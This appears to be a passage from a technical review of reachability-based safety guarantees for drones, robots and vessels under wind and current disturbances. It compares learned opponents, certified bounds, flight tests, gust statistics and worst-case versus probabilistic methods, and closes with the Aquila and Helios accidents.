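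Teoh and colleagues measured this effect in their game between two cars. They chose 100 starting states from which the evader should barely be able to escape, and played each evader against several pursuers. The grid pursuer in the table comes from the numerical solution and is close to the best possible.

| Evader's training | Caught by DeepReach's pursuer | Caught by its own method's pursuer | Caught by the grid pursuer |
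|---|---|---|---|
| Grid solution | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| MADR | 1% | 17% | 17% |
| ISAACS | 20% | 32% | 60% |
| DeepReach | 45% | 45% | 71% |

An engineer who tested the MADR evader only against DeepReach's pursuer would see it caught once in 100 games, when a better pursuer catches it 17 times. The ISAACS evader looks almost twice as safe against its own training partner as it really is. (Even the grid's evader loses 10% of games it should win, probably because of small numerical errors so close to the boundary.)

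The same thing happened with real robots. On average, the MADR evader survived for 243 seconds against DeepReach's pursuer and 15 seconds against the grid's pursuer. In the ten-variable game of Feng and colleagues, two pursuers using a standard planning method never caught the learned evader in 50 games, while two learned pursuers caught it in 42% of games.

If the controller is weak, the vehicle fails from states that are actually safe, which makes the designer too cautious. A weak opponent makes the designer too confident, and running more simulations against the same opponent does not correct this error.

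Learned opponents are often weak because the score depends only on the most dangerous moment of a flight, so in many states no single gust changes it and they have little to learn from. Teoh and colleagues also point out that errors in a learned solution build up as the game gets longer, which weakens the pursuer, whose strategy assumes a perfect evader. They gave their pursuer a second rule, to stay close until capture becomes possible. With this rule, the pursuer kept the evader within capture distance 26.4% of the time in tests with real drones, up from 11.6% without it.

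A sensible test would use several opponents, including some trained after the controller is final, because each one can reveal new failures. But for a vehicle with 13 variables, there is no grid solution to show how far the strongest opponent is from the best possible one.

### Certificates that cover every disturbance

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, remove the learned opponent from the test. Their robot drives on the ground and must be able to reach a safe area within 8 seconds without hitting an obstacle. For each random start, they simulate one run with no disturbance and record the commands. They then calculate how far any permitted disturbance could move the robot from that path if it repeated the same commands. After t seconds, the distance is at most

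r(t) = dt + ½vωt²,

where d is the greatest speed at which the disturbance can push the robot, v is the robot's top speed and ω is the greatest error in its turning rate. The first term is the direct push. The second arises because a growing error in heading sends the robot off to the side.

A start counts as a success only if the undisturbed path misses every obstacle by more than r(t) and ends at least that far inside the safe area. The calculation covers every disturbance within the bound, including the most harmful one, so only the choice of starts is random.

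In their example, the robot drives at up to 1 metre per second, d is about 0.03 metres per second and ω is 0.01 radians per second. After 8 seconds, r is 0.55 metres. If both disturbances were ten times as strong, r would be 5.5 metres. The safe area has a radius of 2 metres, so no run of that length could pass. The bound grows so quickly because the robot follows a fixed schedule, like the drone that could not stay between two walls. A robot that corrected its course could do much better, but this calculation does not account for corrections.

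The method has to choose a threshold for each new map of obstacles. Trying 30 thresholds and keeping the most permissive one that passes creates 30 chances for a threshold to pass by luck, so Muenprasitivej and Aksaray divide the permitted chance of error by 30. In the earlier example, this would raise the number of flights only from 13,809 to about 17,200.

The certified set contained about 78% of the states in the true safe set, and in tests on 20 maps it contained no unsafe state. In another 4,000 simulated runs with random disturbances, the robot arrived late twice and never hit anything. The certificate guarantees less than these tests showed, since it allows failures from up to 5% of starting states when the robot uses the larger, map-specific set. The robot's state also has only three variables, and the network was trained on 250 exact grid solutions, which nobody could compute for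 a full quadrotor. For this robot, the network's advantage is speed, since it updates the safe set for a new obstacle in less than half the time an exact grid solution takes.

Another option is to prove a limit on the residual in every state. For the drone between two walls, suppose a program proved that the network's residual never exceeds 0.05. The learned value could then be too high by at most 0.05 metres for each second left. With 10.4 seconds left, the largest possible error is 0.52 metres. Subtracting it from the misleading value of +0.12 gives −0.4, which correctly classifies the drone as unsafe. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray cite researchers who have proved such limits with automated logic solvers. The resulting safe set needs no random sample or simulated opponent, but the proof does not cover the controller that engineers derive from the network's slopes, so they must verify it separately.

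## Flight tests in wind, and whether real wind keeps within the bound

Neither a proof nor a simulation can confirm that real wind stays within the disturbance bound. Flight tests can at least show how a supervised vehicle behaves when the wind is within the bound, and whether the vehicle detects in time that the wind has exceeded it.

The most informative tests are still three by Fisac and colleagues, whose supervisor takes over when the value function V reaches zero. They flew small quadrotors indoors, between the floor and a ceiling limit of 2.8 metres, and cameras in the room measured the position. A separate controller handled sideways motion, so the game had only two variables, height and vertical speed. The speed changes at the rate

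thrust − gravity + d,

with each term in metres per second squared. The disturbance d is therefore an acceleration here. It stands for every force that the simple model leaves out, including wind.

### Learning to fly while falling

In the first test, the learned controller started with all its weights at zero, so it commanded no thrust. Its task was to alternate between heights of 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres. The supervisor used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² on d.

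The quadrotor never crashed during the test. It started in mid-air and fell until it reached the edge of the safe set, where the supervisor commanded full thrust and stopped it a short distance above the floor. The two controllers then alternated there for some time, because the learner lost height whenever it regained control. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb. After 60 seconds it was roughly following the prescribed heights, and the supervisor stepped in only during the fast descents.

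The supervisor can therefore protect a vehicle from a controller with no skill. It also slowed training, because this algorithm learns from the effects of its own commands and learned little while the supervisor was in control. The test included no deliberately generated wind, so it provides no evidence about gusts.

### A bound learned from ten seconds of flight

In the second test, the quadrotor replaced the fixed bound with one learned from its measurements. After 10 seconds, a Gaussian process gave, for each state, a range that contained the disturbance with 95% probability. This range became the new bound, and computing a new safe set from it took about 2 seconds.

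The new bound was too narrow because it relied on few measurements, so the new safe set was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the bound, and the supervisor several times stopped it from descending to the floor. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the first. The quadrotor then resumed its task, and low confidence in the bound no longer triggered the supervisor. The whole flight stayed inside this final set, including the part before the program had computed it.

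The 95% figure applies to one state at a time. If the bound had an independent 5% chance of being wrong in each of 20 states, it would have only a 36% chance of being right in all of them. Disturbances in neighbouring states tend to be similar, so the true chance is higher, but it is hard to calculate. Fisac and colleagues had numerical methods that could handle about 25 states at once, but during the flights they checked only the current state.

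### A fan switched on without warning

For that check, the supervisor keeps updating its estimate of the disturbance and calculates the probability λ that the disturbance is within the bound. It takes over if

V(x) ≤ 0 or λ(x) ≤ λ₀,

where the designer chooses the threshold λ₀. Suppose the bound is ±2 m/s² and initially has a probability of 95%. If new measurements move the estimate from 0 to 1 m/s² without changing its uncertainty, λ falls to 83%. At 2 m/s² it is 50%. The supervisor can therefore react before the disturbance exceeds the bound.

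The third test used a lighter quadrotor, which wind affects more, and a fixed bound of ±2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor. It blew at the quadrotor from the side and slightly upward, so its effect was strongest at low heights. The quadrotor had to use extra control effort to stay upright and in place, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include.

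| Test | Bound on d | Online check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained controller | ±1.5 m/s² | off | no crash, rough tracking after 60 s |
| Learned bound | ±1.5 m/s², then the 95% range | on | stayed inside the final safe set |
| Fan | ±2 m/s² | on | stayed out of the airflow near the floor |
| Fan | ±2 m/s² | off | struck the floor repeatedly |

The two fan flights differed only in the online check, and their outcomes were very different. But each was flown only once, and the fan made for an easy test. It blew steadily in one place, so the quadrotor met the wind gradually on the way down and could retreat upward. A sudden gust that filled the room would have given the supervisor much less warning. The check also guarantees only that the safe command will probably keep V from falling at that moment.

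### Why a smaller safe set can remain valid

The quadrotor was able to retreat from the fan because part of its safe set was still valid. By the result described earlier, keeping V at or above some level α only requires the bound to hold where V equals α.

Suppose a quadrotor can accelerate upward at up to 4 m/s² after overcoming gravity, and the bound allows a downward disturbance of 1.5. Its net authority is 2.5 m/s². If it is at height h and falling at speed s, full thrust stops it at a height of

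V = h − s²/5.

Suppose a fan pushes the quadrotor down at 5 m/s², but only below 0.3 metres. The quadrotor can't recover there, so the original safe set is wrong to include states such as hovering at 0.1 metres.

The states with V = 0.5 include hovering at 0.5 metres, falling at 1 metre per second at 0.7 metres, and falling at 2 metres per second at 1.3 metres. All are above the fan's airflow, where the bound is right. A quadrotor that applies full thrust whenever V drops to 0.5 never gets low enough to reach the airflow, so the error in the bound does not matter.

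If the airflow reached up to 0.6 metres, the designer would have to choose an α of at least 0.6. If it filled the room, no smaller set would work. The quadrotor also has to be inside the smaller set when the fan starts, so one hovering at 0.2 metres has no guarantee.

### Recomputing the safe set during operation

Restricting the vehicle to a smaller safe set can rule out space that it needs. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) therefore recomputed the safe set after the wind changed. All their results come from simulations.

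Each computation started from the previous safe set and used a coarse grid before a finer one. In a simulated version of the fan test, this cut the update time from 2.43 seconds to 0.71. During the update, the quadrotor stayed in a smaller set. It then learned that this wind pushed it away from the floor, so it could safely fly low again.

They also simulated a quadrotor with ten variables by splitting the model into three parts, two with four variables each and one with two. An update took 206.6 seconds on average, which is fast enough for a lasting change of wind but much too slow for a gust. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Learning-based Tracking Control for Quadrotors under Wind Disturbances*, likewise used a Gaussian process to learn the effect of wind while a simulated quadrotor avoided moving obstacles.

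Starting from the previous safe set also allows rapid updates in real flights. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) flew a quadrotor through a narrow passage with a fan blowing in it. Their program updated the safe set two to five times a second on a desktop computer. The quadrotor got through in 9 out of 10 flights, and the researchers suspect that uneven airflow from the fan caused the one failure. When the program assumed still air, the quadrotor hit the wall in 10 out of 10 flights.

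This comparison shows that knowing the wind helps, but the quadrotor had unusually good information. The researchers had measured suitable bounds for different fan speeds beforehand and simulated the sensor that told the quadrotor it had entered the airflow, whereas a drone at a dam would have to measure the wind itself.

In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) flew a quadrotor in wind from a fan, without a wind sensor or a wind bound fitted to that fan. Their program compares the quadrotor's recent motion with the predictions of 250,000 models, each assuming a different wind force, and uses the model that best fits the last three measurements. In eight flights past an obstacle, with the fan pushing the quadrotor toward it, the quadrotor always kept its required distance. With a model that assumed still air, it came too close in six of eight flights.

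The flights used only the best-fitting model, so they tested rapid adaptation rather than worst-case control. The program can also keep every model that fits nearly as well and choose a command that is safe under all of them. In simulation, this increased the median clearance from 16.7 centimetres to as much as 26.7. The proof assumes that one of the models kept predicts outcomes at least as bad as the real ones, and that some command is safe under all of them.

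Wind often changes from place to place. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) treats this variation as a disturbance that grows with time as the drone flies into it. The drone measures the current wind and how fast it is rising, and assumes that it will keep rising at that rate up to a known maximum. If the wind is 1 metre per second, rises by 0.5 every second and can reach 4, the drone has 6 seconds to reach a refuge where it can withstand the maximum. In the paper's simulated city, the refuge is the open air above the roofs.

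They also tested the method on small drones flying between stacked boxes. A drone using the method did not crash in five flights, while one that assumed the current wind would continue crashed in four of five. However, the researchers simulated the wind by altering the position measurements, because real gusts upset such light drones too much.

| Flight test | Disturbance | Failures with adaptation | Failures without |
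|---|---|---|---|
| Passage with a fan | real airflow, simulated sensor | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Flight past an obstacle | real airflow | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Model city | imitated in the position data | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The improvements are too large to be luck, but there were too few flights to show high reliability. Eight flights without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 31%. For one failure in ten flights, the upper limit is 39%.

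Other recent flight tests combine wind estimates with different methods. In *SEAL*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) calculate the region around the planned path into which wind could push a quadrotor, and keep that region clear of obstacles. In *GustPilot*, Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a planner in randomly varied fan jets and flew it on a 50-gram quadrotor. Their method relies on training and fast corrections rather than solving a worst-case game.

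Fisac, Tonkens and AL-Sunni all used cameras in the room to locate the vehicle in their tests. Outdoors, a drone has to estimate its position, and errors in that estimate can make a safe set unsafe even when the wind bound is right. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* simulated a quadrotor with an uncertain position flying toward an obstacle in the worst-case wind. An ordinary safety filter intervened too late, and the quadrotor collided in 70.8% of 2,000 runs.

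### Where a bound can come from

Suppose an operator measures the strongest gust on each of 99 flights in similar weather and sets the bound r to the highest. The strongest gust of the next flight is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it exceeds r is 1 in 100. This holds for any distribution of gusts, as long as the flights are alike. But reducing the chance to 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 flights.

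Public weather records are of limited use for checking whether wind stays within the bound. Weather stations normally report a gust as the highest three-second average, measured ten metres above open ground. Averaging smooths out shorter peaks, and the wind beside a dam can be quite different from the wind at a station.

Certification rules offer ready-made gusts. The US rule for large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.341, describes a gust whose speed rises and falls smoothly with the distance s that the aeroplane has flown into it:

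gust speed = ½U(1 − cos(πs/H)), for s from 0 to 2H.

H is the distance over which the gust builds up, and it ranges from 9 to 107 metres. At normal cruising speeds, the reference value for U is 17 metres per second at sea level and 13 at 15,000 feet. The rule then reduces U for shorter gusts and adjusts it for the type of aeroplane. Engineers must examine enough values of H to find the one that loads the structure most.

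Using 17 metres per second as r without further thought would be a mistake, because the rule concerns structural strength and its gust has one prescribed shape. An opponent in the game could send several gusts in a row and time each one to do the most harm, so a proof for the prescribed gust would not cover this opponent. Most small drones also could not be proved safe against an opponent limited to 17 metres per second. The figure represents a rare gust rather than a physical maximum, and the structure has to withstand 1.5 times the resulting load.

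A forecast can supply the steady wind, but then r has to cover the forecast error as well as the turbulence. Forecasts describe averages over large areas, so they miss the eddies around a building or a ridge.

### Turbulence models without a maximum

The same certification rule requires an analysis with continuous random turbulence. The standard models, named after Hugh Dryden and Theodore von Kármán, are normally used with Gaussian-distributed gust speeds. A Gaussian distribution has no largest value, so gusts have some chance of exceeding any r. The Gaussian process of Fisac and colleagues has the same property, and they obtain a finite bound by cutting off the distribution at a chosen probability.

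For a smoothly varying Gaussian gust, the average number of times per second that its speed rises past r is

N exp(−r² / (2σ²)),

where σ is the root-mean-square gust speed and N is how often per second the speed rises through zero. With N = 0.1, the average time between such events is as follows.

| Bound r | σ = 1.5 m/s | σ = 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 43 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 7 m/s | 6 days | 76 minutes |

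For the airship with a propeller speed of 7.5 metres per second, raising r from 5 to 7 lengthened the danger zone from 200 to 1,000 metres. In the calmer turbulence, where σ is 1.5, the higher bound would reduce the number of exceedances by a factor of about 200. But if σ is really 2, the wind would exceed that bound every 76 minutes instead of every six days. Estimates for rare gusts are even less certain, because real turbulence tends to contain more extreme gusts than a Gaussian model predicts.

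### Worst case or probability?

Wind can exceed any practical bound, so even a worst-case proof only bounds the probability of a collision, which is at most the probability that the wind exceeds r. For a one-hour flight with σ = 1.5 and r = 7, that limit is about 0.7%. Supporters of a probabilistic treatment can reasonably argue that a designer should calculate the collision risk directly. This would give a much lower figure, because most strong gusts come when no obstacle is near or end too soon to matter.

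Worst-case control can also prevent a vehicle from completing its task. *From Space to Time* tested each method in a simulated city on 50 flights with ten goals.

| Assumption about the wind (simulation) | Flights with a safety violation | Average closest distance to a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum wind everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
| Current wind continues | 96% | 1.09 |
| Wind keeps rising at the measured rate | 2% | 0.78 |

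These figures are for safe sets computed on a grid. The drone that assumed maximum wind everywhere often stayed in its starting area. When a neural network learned the value functions instead, the version with rising wind had violations in 34% of flights. Many of these happened outside the windy areas, so errors in the network were largely responsible.

AL-Sunni and colleagues found something similar in simulation. Their worst-case filter kept the quadrotor safe in runs from all 26 starting points, but the quadrotor never reached the goal because the filter made it climb out of the test area within 0.35 seconds. This result exaggerates the drawbacks of worst-case control, because the filter could adjust only the total thrust, while most of the methods it was compared with could also tilt the quadrotor.

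The best argument for a worst-case proof is that it requires only the wind's maximum strength, while a probability depends on details of the wind that are hard to measure. The earlier figure of 1 in 60 million for ten gusts in a row toward an obstacle assumes that the gusts are independent. If the wind keeps its direction for all ten, the chance is 1 in 6. Real wind lies between these two cases, and a designer who is wrong about how long gusts persist can underestimate the risk by a factor of millions.

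The two treatments can be combined. Suppose the airship's proof assumes r = 5 metres per second, and a gust of 7 metres per second blows toward the obstacle for 2 seconds. The gust pushes the airship at most (7 − 5) × 2 = 4 metres closer to the obstacle than the proof allows for. Adding 4 metres to the obstacle's radius of 50 covers this gust at any moment of the approach and lengthens the danger zone only from 200 to 216 metres. Protecting against a constant wind of 7 metres per second would require a danger zone of 1,000 metres. Because the worst-case proof covers wind up to 5 metres per second, the designer needs statistics only for the total extra distance that gusts above that speed could push the airship during one approach.

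This works for the airship because its position is the only state. A heavier vehicle would need a larger margin if a gust left it with extra speed toward the obstacle.

### Vessels weaker than the current

Sometimes the flow is stronger than the vehicle. *Stranding Risk for Underactuated Vessels in Complex Ocean Currents* simulates vessels in currents of up to 1.4 metres per second, with engines that give them less speed than the typical error in the current forecast. The simulations use 2022 current data for the north-east Pacific, with one ocean model as the real current and another as the forecast to reproduce realistic errors. A vessel counts as stranded when it enters water less than 150 metres deep.

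Of 10,000 vessels that drifted without power, 1.67% stranded within 10 days and 5.04% within 90. The researchers then simulated 1,146 trips near shallow water, each lasting up to 10 days.

| Controller (simulation) | Stranded | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting without power | 4.89% | 2.53% |
| Plans with the forecast, ignores shallow water | 4.71% | 36.91% |
| Same, but steers away within 20 km of shallow water | 2.53% | 36.82% |
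| Plans around shallow water, trusts the forecast | 0.96% | 37.26% |
| Same, but assumes an adversarial error of 0.1 m/s | 1.92% | 33.16% |

Planning around shallow water prevented about four fifths of the strandings without reducing the number of successful trips. This works because the vessel can use its small thrust days in advance to choose a current that leads somewhere safe.

In the last row, which is the most relevant to the dispute, the assumed error of 0.1 equals the vessel's propulsion and could cancel it entirely. The real error is often larger still, so the cautious version has no guarantee. It stranded on about 22 trips, compared with 11 for the version that trusted the forecast, although a difference of this size could be partly chance. A worst-case method offers little when the vehicle cannot overcome the assumed error and the real error often exceeds it.

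A drone can also avoid strong wind by not setting out. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) simulates six drones that fly to wildfires at 20 metres per second. The background wind is 12 metres per second, but near a smoke plume it peaks at 30 during an 80-second episode. A drone that stayed in the strongest wind for that long would be carried back at least 800 metres. The program sends a drone only if it can reach the fire within 10 minutes in the assumed wind. Otherwise, no drone goes to that fire until the wind or the drones' positions change. Outside a simulation, this decision would again depend on a forecast.

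### Aircraft lost to gusts

Accidents with large, light unmanned aircraft show that gusts can destroy a vehicle without pushing it into an obstacle. Facebook's Aquila, a solar-powered aircraft with a wider wingspan than a Boeing 737, made its first full-scale flight in Arizona on 28 June 2016. On the approach to landing, gusts lifted it above its planned path. The autopilot lowered the nose to return to the path, and the aircraft exceeded its speed limit. Part of the right wing failed shortly before touchdown, but nobody was hurt.

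The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the failure to gusts that took the aircraft beyond its speed limit. It named a lack of drag as a contributing factor, because the autopilot could not descend steeply and stay slow at the same time. A game that modelled only the path would have left out this danger. The safety condition also has to include the speed limit, as it does for the jet of Botkin and colleagues. The control inputs have to be strong enough to keep the aircraft on a safe path and within its speed limit in a gust.

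NASA's Helios, another solar-powered aircraft, broke up near Hawaii on 26 June 2003. After it met turbulence, its long wing bent upward and stayed bent. In that shape, the aircraft pitched up and down more and more strongly until it exceeded its design speed and the wing came apart. NASA's investigators concluded that the available methods of analysis had failed to predict the aircraft's sensitivity to disturbances. The equations of motion were wrong for the bent wing, so a higher wind bound would not have corrected the error.
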